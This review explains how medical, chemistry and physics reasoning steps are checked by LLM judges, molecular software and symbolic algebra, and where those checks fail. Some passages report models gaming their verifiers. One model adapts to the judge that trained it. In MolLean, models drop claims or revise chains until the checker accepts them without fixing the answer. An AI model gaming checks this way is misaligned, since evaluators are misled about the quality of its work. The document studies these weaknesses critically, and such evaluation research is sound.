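Yun and colleagues compared Med-PRM's labels with experts' on three easy questions and three hard ones, which Llama 3.1 8B rarely answered correctly. Experts labelled every step in five chains per question, 180 steps in all. Correlation with their labels:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Med-PRM's labelling judge | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Rollout soft labels | 0.64 | 0.34 |
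| Rollout hard labels | 0.70 | 0.31 |

If the experts and the automatic method each marked half the steps as wrong, a correlation of 0.71 would mean that they agree on about 86% of steps, and 0.31 would mean about 66%. The judge has almost no advantage over hard labels on easy questions, but on hard questions rollout labels are much closer to chance.

The result for hard questions rests on only three questions, with 15 chains and perhaps 90 steps between them. If the steps were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 0.59 to 0.80 for the judge's 0.71 and about 0.14 to 0.51 for the soft labels' 0.34. But the steps are not independent, because all five chains for a question concern the same patient. A judge that misunderstands one disease could get many of that question's 30 labels wrong. For predicting performance on other hard questions, the effective sample size is therefore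 closer to the number of questions than to the number of steps.

The comparison also covers only the labelling judge, not the finished verifier, which has no answer key.

### Judging a chain against an expert's steps

Much larger comparisons exist for judges that have a reference rationale, an expert's own written steps for the question. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models*, built MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 difficult questions. Two physicians wrote reasoning steps for each question, and a third settled their disagreements. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, then receives the question, a model's chain and one expert step at a time, and decides whether the chain supports that step:

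score = expert steps that the chain covers / all expert steps

One question concerns a 62-year-old man who develops a fever, a cough and a shadow on his chest X-ray after a week in hospital for a stroke. The expert rationale has three steps: the fever and blood count suggest a bacterial infection, the timing suggests pneumonia caught in hospital, and the most common cause in such patients is *Staphylococcus aureus*. Llama 3.3 70B covered the first two steps but chose *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, so it scored 2/3.

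Zhou and colleagues compared this method with a judge that had no expert steps. The second judge had to estimate how many steps the question needed and then count how many the chain contained. They scored twelve models with each method:

| | Lowest-scoring model | Highest-scoring model | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical experts | 0.45 | 0.76 | – |
| Judge with expert steps | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.68 to 0.87 |
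| Judge without expert steps | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.01 to 0.27 |

The correlations are given as ranges because Zhou and colleagues calculated one for each model. Without the expert steps, the judge scored chains far too high and could barely distinguish good ones from bad ones. This weakness matters most for open-ended reasoning. Measures of textual similarity to the expert rationale did little better, with correlations from −0.17 to 0.45.

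A judge also has to be capable enough to use the expert steps. Seven larger judges gave the same Llama 3.3 70B chains average scores between 0.52 and 0.55, while three small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, gave them between 0.70 and 0.89. Newer models might do better without a reference than GPT-4o-mini did, but that needs testing.

The correlations are high partly because the experts and the judge checked the chains for the same list of steps. The figures therefore show that a model can recognise whether a chain contains a given idea about as well as an expert can. The judge without the list had to draw up its own, so it could understand a chain and still disagree with the experts about which steps the question needs.

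Like MedCEG's reward, this score measures only coverage, so it doesn't show that a chain's other steps are right. In the pneumonia example, Llama's chain describes the patient's normal white blood cell count of 8,900 as "slightly elevated". This error doesn't lower the score because the chain still reaches the expert's conclusion that the infection is bacterial.

The score resembles recall without precision, so a model can raise it by writing more. This may partly explain why MedGemma-27B had the best reasoning score but answered only 38% of the questions correctly, while OpenAI's o3 answered 69% correctly but had a lower reasoning score. Zhou and colleagues instead point out that a chain's reasoning and its answer can differ in quality, and that some models may have seen the answers in training.

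Evaluations can report factual accuracy and completeness separately. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) reports that about 90% of the reasoning steps of most leading models are consistent with established medical knowledge, while the completeness of their reasoning is usually between 70% and 80%. At 90% accuracy, a ten-step chain would contain one false step on average, and measuring completeness would not reveal it.

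Physicians can also compare chains directly. *MedGuideX* (2026) trains a model on decision logic from clinical guidelines and uses an LLM judge to measure how many of the clinicians' steps the model recovers. Two physicians also each compared 20 pairs of responses without knowing which model wrote them. Excluding ties, they preferred the trained model's reasoning in 92% of comparisons for completeness, 85% for faithfulness to the evidence and 79% for validity. Together with the overall win rate of 76.9%, these percentages imply that 20 of the 40 comparisons for faithfulness were ties, so the model won 17 and lost 3. Its advantage was largest in completeness, which is also what the LLM judge measures. However, both chains in a pair can contain errors, so a physician's preference doesn't show that the reasoning is correct.

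### A check with one medical student

Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Failure Cascades*, used GPT-5-mini as a judge to train models that answer questions about medical images. The judge marked every sentence of a chain as valid or invalid, with access to the reference rationale and the correct answer. To test the judge, one medical student marked 355 steps from 100 chains by the same criteria and agreed with it on 84.8% of them, with a kappa of 0.71.

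This level of agreement is almost the same as that between the two physicians in *MedPRMBench*, but one student cannot stand in for expert consensus. The student and the judge may both have missed something a specialist would notice, and nobody knows which was right when they disagreed.

The criteria were also easy to satisfy. A step passed if it matched the reference rationale or contributed to the correct answer, and any sentence that named the answer counted as contributing. Jung and colleagues reasonably wanted to allow for more than one route to a diagnosis, but a sentence could contradict the reference and still pass by naming the right disease. Two raters who followed the rules would agree that it passed. Stage-by-stage agreement on medical calculations was similarly high for steps that raters could compare with a reference.

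### Rare errors

Test sets often contain many more errors than a verifier would meet in use. Suppose a verifier catches 80% of wrong steps and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound ones. If physicians' labels are correct, its agreement with them depends on how common errors are:

| Share of steps that are wrong | Agreement | Kappa | Flagged steps that are really wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 86% | 0.71 | 84% |
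| 10% | 89% | 0.53 | 47% |
| 2% | 90% | 0.21 | 14% |

The verifier is equally good in every row. As errors become rarer, percent agreement rises slightly, but the flags become much less useful. A doctor checking the flags in the last row would find about six false alarms for every real error. Kappa does fall as errors become rarer, but this means that kappas from test sets with different shares of errors are not comparable. In Jung and colleagues' check of final answers, for example, agreement with the student was 87.4% on one dataset and 85.3% on another, while kappa fell from 0.73 to 0.63. They attribute the lower kappa mainly to the second dataset's higher proportion of wrong answers.

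Neither measure weights disagreements by the harm they could cause. A verifier that disagrees with a physician on 5 steps in 100 gets the same score whether those steps are clumsily worded or overlook a drug allergy. Reporting error recall separately for dangerous errors would show the difference, provided the test contains enough of them.

### Labels that a machine proposed first

The two physicians who labelled the same chains in *MedPRMBench* worked independently of each other, but both saw the same machine-proposed labels. If a physician accepted a proposed label, it became that physician's answer. This can cause anchoring, in which a first suggestion biases later judgements towards it.

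Suppose that both physicians simply accept the proposal on 40 of 100 steps, and that on the other 60 they judge for themselves and agree 75% of the time. They would agree on 40 + 45 = 85 steps, the same rate as in the benchmark. With chance agreement at 50%, kappa would be 0.70 for all the steps but only 0.50 for the 60 they judged for themselves.

The physicians did not accept everything they reviewed. In *MedPRMBench*, a second physician reviewed the first one's work and corrected 17% of the records. In *DDx-TRACE*, GPT-5.2 drafted the structure of each case, including the wording of the diagnostic steps, and physicians corrected its mistakes in 137 of 211 cases. These figures include only the mistakes that physicians noticed, so they can't be used to estimate how many proposals a physician would have rejected if asked to label the chain from scratch.

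Researchers could measure how much proposals influence physicians by giving some physicians none, or by planting false ones and counting how many the physicians accept. *MedAgent-R1* took the smaller precaution of having physicians write reference claims for the questions before rating any model's answers, without knowing which model they were rating. Their ratings for use of evidence had a rank correlation of 0.84 with an automated score. But if that score relies on the reference claims, part of this agreement is between the physicians' ratings and their own claims.

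### Errors that judges share

Agreement among several models is weak evidence that they are right. *DDx-TRACE* had models and a human judge whether diagnoses and locations were clinically acceptable. The models agreed with each other 91% to 94% of the time, but with the human only 70% to 74% of the time. If Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 had disagreed with the human independently, they would have agreed with each other only about 61% of the time. They agreed 94% of the time, so most of their disagreements with the human were on the same cases. The human may have been wrong in some of these cases, but a third model's vote would not show which ones.

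The same concern applies to *MedPRMBench*, which screened physicians' corrections by having three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4) vote on the error labels, then tested those same models. The screening may have made the test easier for models that label errors similarly, but it cannot have helped all of them much, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 63.6%.

Physicians also miss flaws in reasoning. Jin and colleagues used one physician for each of nine specialties and found that those who answered more of the quiz questions correctly also found flaws in a larger share of GPT-4V's explanations, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The specialties may have differed in difficulty, so this does not prove that better physicians are better at finding flaws. If they are, a verifier that agrees closely with a weaker physician overlooks some of the same mistakes.

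A judge's measured agreement with people may also not hold for a model trained against that judge. Jung and colleagues' method, which aims to prevent errors early in a chain, reduced the share of chains whose first error came early from 21.6% with standard reinforcement learning to 13.4%, as judged by GPT-5-mini, which had also supplied the training rewards. The share fell from 24.1% to 19.4% when GPT-5.4 was the judge, and from 23.3% to 16.7% with Claude 4.5 Haiku. The improvement was largest under the judge used in training, which suggests that the model had partly adapted to that particular judge. The medical student had marked chains from a model without this training, so the kappa of 0.71 may be too high for the trained model's chains.

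## Checking chemistry steps with molecular software and mechanism rules

Software can check some chemistry steps by calculation, without expert labels or a judge model. It usually reads molecules in SMILES, a notation that writes each molecule as a line of text. Letters stand for atoms, parentheses enclose side branches, and a matching pair of digits closes a ring. Most hydrogens are omitted. Cyclohexane, a ring of six carbons, is `C1CCCCC1`. Tert-butyl bromide, a carbon atom attached to three methyl groups and a bromine, is `CC(C)(C)Br`.

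SMARTS, a related notation, describes patterns to look for inside molecules. The pattern `[CX4](C)(C)(C)Br` finds a bromine on a carbon that has three carbon neighbours. RDKit, a free software library, reads both notations, and a short program that uses it can decide:

- whether every atom has a permissible number of bonds (it rejects `CC(C)(C)(C)O`, in which one carbon has five)
- whether two strings describe the same molecule (`OC(C)(C)C` and `CC(C)(C)O` are both tert-butanol, and RDKit converts them to one standard, or canonical, string)
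- how many rings, atoms of an element or matches to a SMARTS pattern a molecule contains
- whether a step conserves atoms and electric charge
- whether an edit preserved the molecule's core structure, usually defined as the Bemis–Murcko scaffold, which keeps the rings and the chains that join them and drops most of the rest

### A balanced step with the wrong mechanism

Suppose a reasoning chain says that tert-butyl bromide reacts with hydroxide to give tert-butanol and bromide:

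`CC(C)(C)Br` + `[OH-]` → `CC(C)(C)O` + `[Br-]`

| | C | H | O | Br | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tert-butyl bromide and hydroxide | 4 | 10 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Tert-butanol and bromide | 4 | 10 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2-methylpropene, water and bromide | 4 | 10 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The first two rows match and every structure is valid. If the chain then claimed that the reaction is SN2, meaning that hydroxide attacks the carbon from the side opposite the bromine and pushes bromide out in a single stage, the claim would be false, but nothing the program counts would change. SN2 works well for methyl bromide, whose carbon is exposed, but in tert-butyl bromide the three methyl groups block this attack. Tert-butanol forms by a different route, SN1, in which bromide leaves first and water or hydroxide then attacks the positively charged carbon.

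The product is also doubtful, because hydroxide is a strong base and mostly removes a hydrogen from tert-butyl bromide instead of attacking the carbon. This gives the products in the third row, which balance too. Counting atoms can therefore rule out impossible steps but can't choose between two possible ones, just as a unit check can pass a physics formula with the wrong constant.

A chemist could write a rule to catch this mistake by flagging any one-stage substitution whose starting material matches the SMARTS pattern above. But someone has to foresee the error, and "one-stage" has to appear in a field of the chain that the program reads.

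### Checking every edit to a molecule

In *MolLean* (Li and Bian, 2026), a model writes its reasoning as a series of edits to a molecule, such as adding an atom or breaking a bond, along with claims about the result. A checker built on Lean, a proof-checking program, applies an edit only if the edit passes its checks, and RDKit supplies measured properties.

In one example, a model attached a new group to a carbon before removing its chlorine. This would have given the carbon five bonds, so the checker rejected the edit. The model then combined both changes into one step, which passed because the checker tests the bonds only after making all the changes in a step. The product was right, but the accepted step skips an intermediate stage. This carbon has a double bond to oxygen, and in the textbook mechanism for such carbons, that bond opens before the chlorine leaves. The checker would presumably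 also accept a one-stage attack on tert-butyl bromide, since it would test the bonds only at the end of the step.

Li and Bian call a chain sound if the checker accepts all of it. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, could revise a rejected chain up to eight times:

| Task | Sound chains | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Build a molecule with given atom counts | 93.4% | 88.8% |
| Predict a reaction's product | 88.2% | 62.8% |
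| Build a molecule from a text description | 79.0% | 33.1% |
| Find starting materials for a product | 88.2% | 20.8% |

The last figure probably understates how often the chemistry is right, because a product can often be made from several sets of starting materials and only the recorded set counts. On that task, the share of sound chains rose from 57.4% after two revisions to 88.2% after eight, but the share of right answers rose only from 20.4% to 20.8%, so the later revisions mostly made chains acceptable without correcting their answers.

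A model can pass the checker by claiming less. In another example, the model proposed the correct salt, but the checker rejected it because a salt consists of two unconnected parts. The model then left out both the chloride and its statement of how much chloride there should be, and the checker accepted the revised answer.

### ChemCoTBench-V2: fixed fields for each step

*From Answers to States* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) has models fill in a template so that their steps can be checked, because ordinary reasoning chains are not written as lists of edits. Its benchmark, ChemCoTBench-V2, has 5,620 samples in 18 tasks covering understanding molecules, editing them, optimising their properties and predicting reactions. A language model summarised the steps that models naturally write for such tasks, and chemists removed those that a program could not check reliably.

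Each step has a name, a short reason in ordinary words and a structured output. For replacing one group with another, the template has six steps:

1. Name the atom where the change happens, the group to remove and the group to add.
2. Count the atoms in the removed group, ignoring hydrogen.
3. Count the atoms in the added group.
4. Write the product in SMILES.
5. Compare the atom counts of the starting molecule and the product.
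6. Compare their ring counts.

The benchmark reports three things separately: whether the final answer is right, whether the model followed the template, and whether the steps pass their checks. The step checks come in two kinds. Type-I checks need no reference and mostly test the chain against RDKit's calculations. Type-II checks compare its fields with a reference chain, which GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote with the right answer in front of them. (The line blurs in some reaction tasks, where a Type-I check also requires the exact reaction type.) For both kinds, one failure fails the whole chain:

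pass rate = chains that pass every check / all chains

Requiring a chain to pass every Type-I check is strict. The substitution template has about a dozen of these checks, and if a model passed each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass all twelve only 54% of the time. Molecular optimisation has many acceptable answers, so it has no Type-II checks. Its score is the average share of five calculated checks that a chain passes.

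A Type-I check can find errors like one Qwen3.5 Plus made when replacing a fluorine with pyrrolidine, a small ring. The model chose the right atom and correctly predicted that the product would have seven rings. But when writing the product as a SMILES string, it reused the digit 1 while another ring with that digit was still open. The string was valid SMILES, but it joined the wrong atoms, and RDKit counted nine rings.

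### Right answers and failed steps

Guo and colleagues tested eight models in May 2026. All of them followed the templates almost perfectly, with average scores of at least 97% in each family of tasks. Averages over the eight models for some of the tasks, in percent:

| Task | Right answers | Pass all Type-I checks | Pass all Type-II checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether two SMILES strings match | 86.9 | 30.2 | 29.9 |
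| Add a group to a molecule | 80.5 | 61.1 | 51.4 |
| Substitute one group for another | 67.8 | 67.6 | 50.6 |
| Predict the next stage of a mechanism | 34.3 | 32.9 | 0 |
| Rank three sets of reaction conditions | 35.3 | 99.4 | 11.6 |

Some of the gap in the first row may come from the template, although the row looks like the clearest case of right answers from bad reasoning. The template asks for each molecule's canonical SMILES and requires it to match RDKit's. If the program compares the strings character by character, a model that writes a different SMILES string for the same molecule fails without having made a chemical mistake.

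In the last row, final-answer accuracy is close to the 33% expected from guessing the best of three conditions. The Type-I checks cover little more than whether the comparisons are complete and agree with the ranking. In one case, three sets of conditions had yields of 37%, 48% and 68%. DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked them in the reverse of the correct order but passed every Type-I check.

The fourth row shows zero because no model ever matched all the reference fields. The cause seems more likely to lie in the benchmark, either a mismatch in how the fields are written or a field that no solver could guess, than in a total lack of sound chains. Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted the next stage correctly in 55% of cases and passed all the Type-I checks, which include conservation of atoms and charge, equally often. Tasks on reagents, solvents and yields also have zeros for all eight models.

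The named steps locate failures more precisely than a final score could. When models added groups to molecules, they most often failed to track the number of rings (29.8% of cases), followed by counting atoms (17.1%). In substitutions, 32.4% of the products differed from the reference. When models counted rings of a particular type, 67.0% of chains failed on the SMARTS pattern, though a person can count rings without writing one.

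The highest failure rates in molecular optimisation, 73.0% to 83.2%, are for preserving the core structure. The check compares the model's yes-or-no claim that the core is preserved with RDKit's result, so these rates measure how often the claim was wrong, not how often the model destroyed the core. Random answers would fail half the time, so the models must be wrong systematically, presumably because they answer "yes" by default. The definition of the core probably also raises the failure rates, because attaching a new ring to a molecule changes its Bemis–Murcko scaffold even if the old core is intact, and a chemist might reasonably answer "yes" in that case.

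Three expert chemists judged the steps of 300 chains. The program agreed with the majority on 87.4% of steps (kappa 0.74), nearly as often as the chemists agreed with one another (90.1%, kappa 0.79). The disagreements were concentrated in optimisation, ranking conditions and finding starting materials, where more than one route can be right.

### oMeBench: weighted steps of a mechanism

A checker has to know the mechanism to catch the mistake about tert-butyl bromide. *oMeBench* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) contains 196 reactions with 858 mechanism steps from textbooks and databases. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the reactions, and experts had to correct 189 of the 196. Each step has one of 30 labels, such as "nucleophilic substitution", and the resulting structure. Agreement on the broader reaction types was very high (kappa 0.95), so chemists seem to find these types easier to label than physicians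 find steps in a diagnosis.

The steps carry weights that add up to 1 for each mechanism. Experts set the weights according to the kind of step, so closing a ring counts for much more than moving a proton. A program aligns the model's steps with the reference, allowing for gaps, and calculates two scores:

S_total = Σ *w* × (1 if the label is right and the structure is identical, otherwise 0)

S_partial = Σ *w* × (similarity of the structures, if the label is right and the similarity is at least 0.6, otherwise 0)

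The similarity is the Tanimoto coefficient, the number of structural features that two molecules share divided by the number found in either. One reaction in the benchmark, the Nazarov cyclization, has four steps with weights of 0.10, 0.57, 0.24 and 0.08. Suppose a model gets everything right except the structure after the second step, the ring closure, and its structure has a similarity of 0.7 to the correct one. Then S_total is 0.43 and S_partial is 0.83. If the model instead draws that structure correctly but mislabels the step, both scores are 0.43.

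This scoring would catch the false claim about tert-butyl bromide. An SN1 reference would list the departure of bromide and the attack on the charged carbon as separate steps, so a single step labelled "nucleophilic substitution" would match neither.

| | Valid structures | Right labels | S_total | S_partial | S_partial with similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.2 | 63.5 | 47.6 | 51.3 | 71.9 |
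| GPT-5.5 | 99.2 | 66.6 | 42.6 | 48.2 | 67.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98.0 | 61.6 | 41.4 | 45.2 | 64.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.2 | 53.1 | 29.1 | 33.6 | 58.6 |

Almost every structure that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote was chemically valid, but the model earned less than half the marks for the mechanism. Its partial score fell from 77.1 on easy reactions to 36.9 on hard ones.

The last column gives scores when the prompt included the mechanisms of the three most similar reactions from a second, machine-expanded dataset. Scores rose by about 20 points or more, but a model could improve this way by copying, even though Xu and Zhang removed exact duplicates. The second dataset comes from templates that experts abstracted from the test reactions, so an example may show the mechanism being tested with different side groups.

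Like MedCEG's reward, the scores measure only coverage, since the alignment's tiny penalty for extra steps serves only to break ties.

### Scoring single electron moves

A reference mechanism is no help with a new reaction. Bran, Neukomm and colleagues (2025), in *Chemical reasoning in LLMs unlocks steerable synthesis planning and reaction mechanism elucidation*, divided the work between a program and a language model. The program lists the legal moves, and the model judges which of them is chemically sensible. There are two kinds of move:

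- In an ionisation, a bond loses one order (a double bond becomes single, or a single bond breaks) and the two atoms take opposite charges.
- In an attack, an atom with a spare pair of electrons forms a bond to an atom with an empty orbital.

They broke 12 reactions into moves of this kind. At each point, the model saw the reactants, the products and the correct moves so far, and rated one possible next move from 0 to 10. It rated the correct move and five legal alternatives separately. The main measure was the gap between them:

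gap = score of the correct move − average score of the five alternatives

They also counted how often the correct move scored strictly highest, which would happen by chance at most 17% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of five models from 2024 and early 2025, averaged 79% over the twelve reactions, with 100% on the three simplest and 42% on the hardest. GPT-4o mini averaged 33%. Newer models would probably do better. But the test always supplied the correct earlier moves, and a model choosing its own moves with 79% accuracy would complete eight without a mistake only about 15% of the time. This is why Bran and colleagues propose using the scores to guide a search that can consider several paths.

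The moves cannot represent the error about tert-butyl bromide, because both SN1 and SN2 are written as ionisation of the carbon–bromine bond followed by an attack from oxygen. Bran and colleagues acknowledge that the sequence of moves does not show whether the bond breaking and the attack happen together. The false claim is wrong only on that point.

### Rewarding matched steps in training

Step matches can also serve as a training reward. In *Learning Mechanistic Reasoning for Chemical Reactions with Large Language Models* (2026), Dang, Tang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write whole mechanisms. RDKit compares the structure after each step with the reference, and the step scores

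- 1 if the structure is identical
- 0.1 if it is a valid molecule but the wrong one
- 0 if it is invalid or missing

The reward is the average over the *T* steps of the reference mechanism:

r = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*_T) / *T*

A response without a results section gets a reward of −0.3, and one whose results the program can't read gets −0.2. If a model gets two of four steps right, writes a valid but wrong molecule for the third and omits the fourth, the reward is 0.525. An SN1 reference for tert-butyl bromide has two steps, so a chain that goes straight to tert-butanol would get (0.1 + 0) / 2 = 0.05 despite reaching the right product.

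The formula appears to match steps by number. If so, one extra proton transfer at the start of a perfect four-step mechanism would misalign every later structure and cut the reward from 1 to about 0.1. oMeBench's alignment avoids this problem but ignores wrong extra steps.

Dang and colleagues tested the model on 319 problems from a Japanese workbook on reaction mechanisms. A model had to give every key intermediate and the product. Exact matches on the first attempt, in percent:

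| | Set A, basic (78 problems) | Set B, graduate (131) | Set C, research (110) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before training | 6.9 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| After training | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 22.3 | 7.8 | 1.0 |

The gain on Set A is about one problem, and the trained model did worse on the other two sets. A version that also supplied the final product gives better evidence of learning, with the score on Set A rising from 1.3% to 10.3%, or from one problem to eight. On 500 held-out reactions from another source, the share of valid structures rose from 28.7% to 88.6% and the share of correct steps from zero to 21.5%. Training therefore improved the model's ability to write valid molecules far more than its ability to choose the right ones.

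### Valid mechanisms that fail and reasons that go unread

A reaction can have more than one correct mechanism, and a reference may give only one of them. In an example from Xu and Zhang, a model proposes a mechanism that converts a hydrazone, a compound with a carbon–nitrogen double bond, into the correct alkene, but their expert calls the steps implausible. The reference mechanism forms a positively charged carbon. The model's mechanism instead removes a second proton, expels the sulfur group and then nitrogen, and finally forms a negatively charged carbon that picks up a proton.

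That is essentially the textbook mechanism of the Shapiro reaction, which makes alkenes from such compounds with two equivalents of a very strong base. The benchmark gives the conditions only as "Base", which fits both routes. The third structure in the model's chain is missing a negative charge, which is a real error, but counting charges would have caught it without marking the whole route wrong. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching may give too little credit to plausible alternatives.

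References can also contain errors that software doesn't detect. Dang and colleagues found that a palladium compound in the original ChemCoTBench had an extra hydrogen on a phosphorus atom. Phosphorus can form five bonds, so a valence check would probably not flag the structure.

ChemCoTBench-V2 has models give a short reason for every step, but it checks only the structured output, and Guo and colleagues state that they do not judge free text. If no field records whether a substitution happens in one stage or two, a model can wrongly write that hydroxide attacks tert-butyl bromide from behind and still pass. Adding that field would expose this error, but not errors that no field covers.

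The template also changes the reasoning it tests. When DeepSeek-V3.2 used templates instead of answering directly, its average success in molecular optimisation rose from 15.9% to 31.5% and its accuracy in matching SMILES strings from 63.7% to 86.3%, but its ring counts became slightly less accurate. The scores therefore measure how well a model reasons when someone has already broken the problem into steps. A chemist who asks the same model an open question may get a different and less reliable chain.

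## Checking physics derivations with units and symbolic algebra

A program can test a line of a physics derivation in two ways without knowing the answer to the problem. It can check that the units on both sides agree, much as chemistry software checks that a step conserves atoms and charge. It can also check that the line follows algebraically from an earlier one. To illustrate what each check catches, suppose the problem is to find the speed of a solid sphere after it rolls from rest, without slipping, down a height *h*.

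### Adding up exponents

Dimensional analysis describes each quantity by its exponents of mass, length and time (and, where needed, of temperature, electric current and so on). A speed is a length divided by a time, so its exponents are (0, 1, −1). The acceleration due to gravity, *g*, has (0, 1, −2), and the height has (0, 1, 0). The arithmetic has three rules:

- Multiplying two quantities adds their exponents.
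- Raising a quantity to a power multiplies its exponents by that power.
- Two quantities can be added or set equal only if all their exponents match.

Pure numbers have exponents of zero, and so must anything inside a sine, an exponential or a logarithm.

Suppose a reasoning chain concludes that *v* = 2*gh*. The exponents of mass, length and time in *gh* are (0, 2, −2), which are those of speed squared, so the line fails the unit check. *v* = √(*gh*) passes because the square root halves the exponents to (0, 1, −1). But √(5*gh*) would pass too, since a pure number doesn't affect the exponents. The check also can't distinguish energy from torque, because both have exponents (1, 2, −2).

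The arithmetic of checking units is trivial, but a program must first identify what each symbol stands for. In a written chain, *T* may be a temperature, a tension, a period or a kinetic energy, and sometimes more than one of these. If the chain substitutes numbers without units early on, the later steps have no dimensions to check.

### Testing whether one line follows from another

A program can check the algebra with a computer algebra system, which manipulates formulas as symbols. To test whether two expressions are equal, the program subtracts one from the other and uses the system to try to simplify the difference to zero.

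Suppose the chain starts from conservation of energy, *mgh* = *mv*²/2. Substituting *v* = √(*gh*) makes the right side *mgh*/2, which is half the left side, so the claim fails. Substituting *v* = √(2*gh*) makes the two sides equal.

| Claimed speed | Units | Follows from *mgh* = *mv*²/2 | Speed after a 1 m drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2*gh* | Fail | No | – |
| √(*gh*) | Pass | No | 3.1 m/s |
| √(2*gh*) | Pass | Yes | 4.4 m/s |
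| √(10*gh*/7) | Pass | No | 3.7 m/s |

The last row is the right answer. The chain left out rotation, which takes up some of the energy:

*mgh* = *mv*²/2 + *Iω*²/2

For a solid sphere of radius *r*, the moment of inertia *I* is 2*mr*²/5, and rolling without slipping means *ω* = *v*/*r*. The right side is then 7*mv*²/10, so *v* = √(10*gh*/7). The claimed speed, √(2*gh*), passes both checks but is 18% too high. It would be correct on a frictionless slope, where the sphere would slide without turning. The error is therefore in the physical model, and a verifier can find it only by comparing the first equation with the situation in the question.

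Symbolic algebra also can't always determine whether two formulas are equal. In 1968 Daniel Richardson proved that no procedure can decide, for every expression built from ordinary functions such as sines, exponentials and absolute values, whether the expression equals zero. The usual fallback is to put random numbers into both formulas and compare the results. One clear disagreement shows that the formulas differ, but repeated agreement only makes equality very likely.

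In *PRISM-PHYSICS*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a checker of this kind for whole equations. It first puts constants and units into a standard form, so that Coulomb's law written with *k* matches the same law written with 1/(4πε₀). It then picks one variable at random, gives the others random values between 2 and 20, solves both equations for the chosen variable and checks whether the solutions agree to within one part in a million. It accepts the equations as equivalent if at least 10 of up to 40 trials produce solutions and none disagree.

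Repeating the trial matters when two formulas differ only in a tiny term. In one case that Zhao and colleagues describe, a single trial misses the difference about half the time, while ten trials in a row all miss it only about one time in a thousand. They use positive numbers because physicists often assume a quantity is positive. For example, Kepler's third law can be written with √(*a*³) or *a*√*a*, which are equal only if the orbit's size *a* is positive.

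### Approximations and natural units

Physicists often replace an expression with a simpler one that is nearly equal, such as sin *θ* with *θ* for a small angle. A strict equality check rejects this step. A better check compares the power series of both expressions up to a stated order. Since sin *θ* = *θ* − *θ*³/6 + …, the two expressions agree up to the second power of *θ*.

The order of approximation that a derivation needs depends on its later steps. For example, a pendulum of length *L* has potential energy *mgL*(1 − cos *θ*). At 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, replacing cos *θ* with 1 changes the cosine by only 0.5% but reduces the energy to zero. The derivation has to keep the next term in the expansion of cos *θ*, which gives an energy of *mgLθ*²/2. A verifier that checks only the line "cos *θ* ≈ 1" could reasonably accept it.

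Random substitution can also lead to the opposite mistake of treating an approximation as exact. The formulas *p* = *mv* and *p* = *mv*/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²) give nearly the same momentum at everyday speeds, but the first is badly wrong for a particle near the speed of light. At 20 metres per second, they differ by about two parts in a quadrillion. If a program has replaced *c* with its value in metres per second and draws speeds between 2 and 20, the two formulas would pass the PRISM-Physics test as equivalent.

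Natural units weaken the dimensional check. Particle physicists often set the speed of light to 1, which gives length and time the same dimension and makes every speed a pure number. Then *gh* is also a pure number, so the incorrect equation *v* = 2*gh* passes. A verifier can avoid this by restoring the missing factors of *c* before it adds up exponents, but the chain has to specify which constants are set to 1.

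### Scoring a derivation against a reference

Most systems that score physics steps compare them with a worked solution. PRISM-Physics turns each reference solution into a graph in which an arrow leads from a formula to any formula that depends on it. The problems come from a collection of American doctoral qualifying questions. A program matches the formulas in a model's chain with those in the graph and gives credit for every match and for everything the match depends on:

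score = (matched formulas + their prerequisites) / all reference formulas

A reference for the rolling sphere might have four formulas: the energy equation with rotation, the moment of inertia, the rolling condition, and the answer, which depends on the other three.

| What the chain contains | Score |
|---|---|
| The first three formulas, then a slip in the algebra | 3/4 |
| Only the right answer | 4/4 |
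| *mgh* = *mv*²/2 and *v* = √(2*gh*) | 0/4 |

Every formula in the graph must lead to a final answer, so a chain with all the right answers gets full marks even if it reached them through a false step. The method is therefore useful for giving partial credit, but it can't detect bad reasoning behind a right answer. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting got 29.4% of the final answers right and scored 54.1% on steps. Zhao and colleagues conclude that grading only answers severely underestimates a model's reasoning. Some of the gap between the two scores arises because their rule can add credit to a wrong answer but can't take any away from a right one.

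*PhysReason* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) scores each step separately. Its 1,200 problems come from entrance exams and competitions and average 8.1 steps each, and 81% include diagrams. For each reference step, a language model finds the matching part of the chain. The step then gets half a mark for the formula and half for the resulting value.

In one example, a line of children 6 metres long crosses a road 6 metres wide at half a metre per second. The model divides 6 by 0.5 and gets a crossing time of 12 seconds. The units and the arithmetic are right, but the last child has to walk 12 metres, which takes 24 seconds. The reference solution reveals this error, which neither a unit check nor an algebra check would find.

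The researchers annotated 1,000 chains by hand to test how well the method finds the first wrong step. With DeepSeek-V3 as the scoring model, the method was right 98.0% of the time. When the same model received the whole chain and reference and had to name the first error directly, it was right 34.5% of the time. Most of the difference seems to come from breaking the comparison into small questions.

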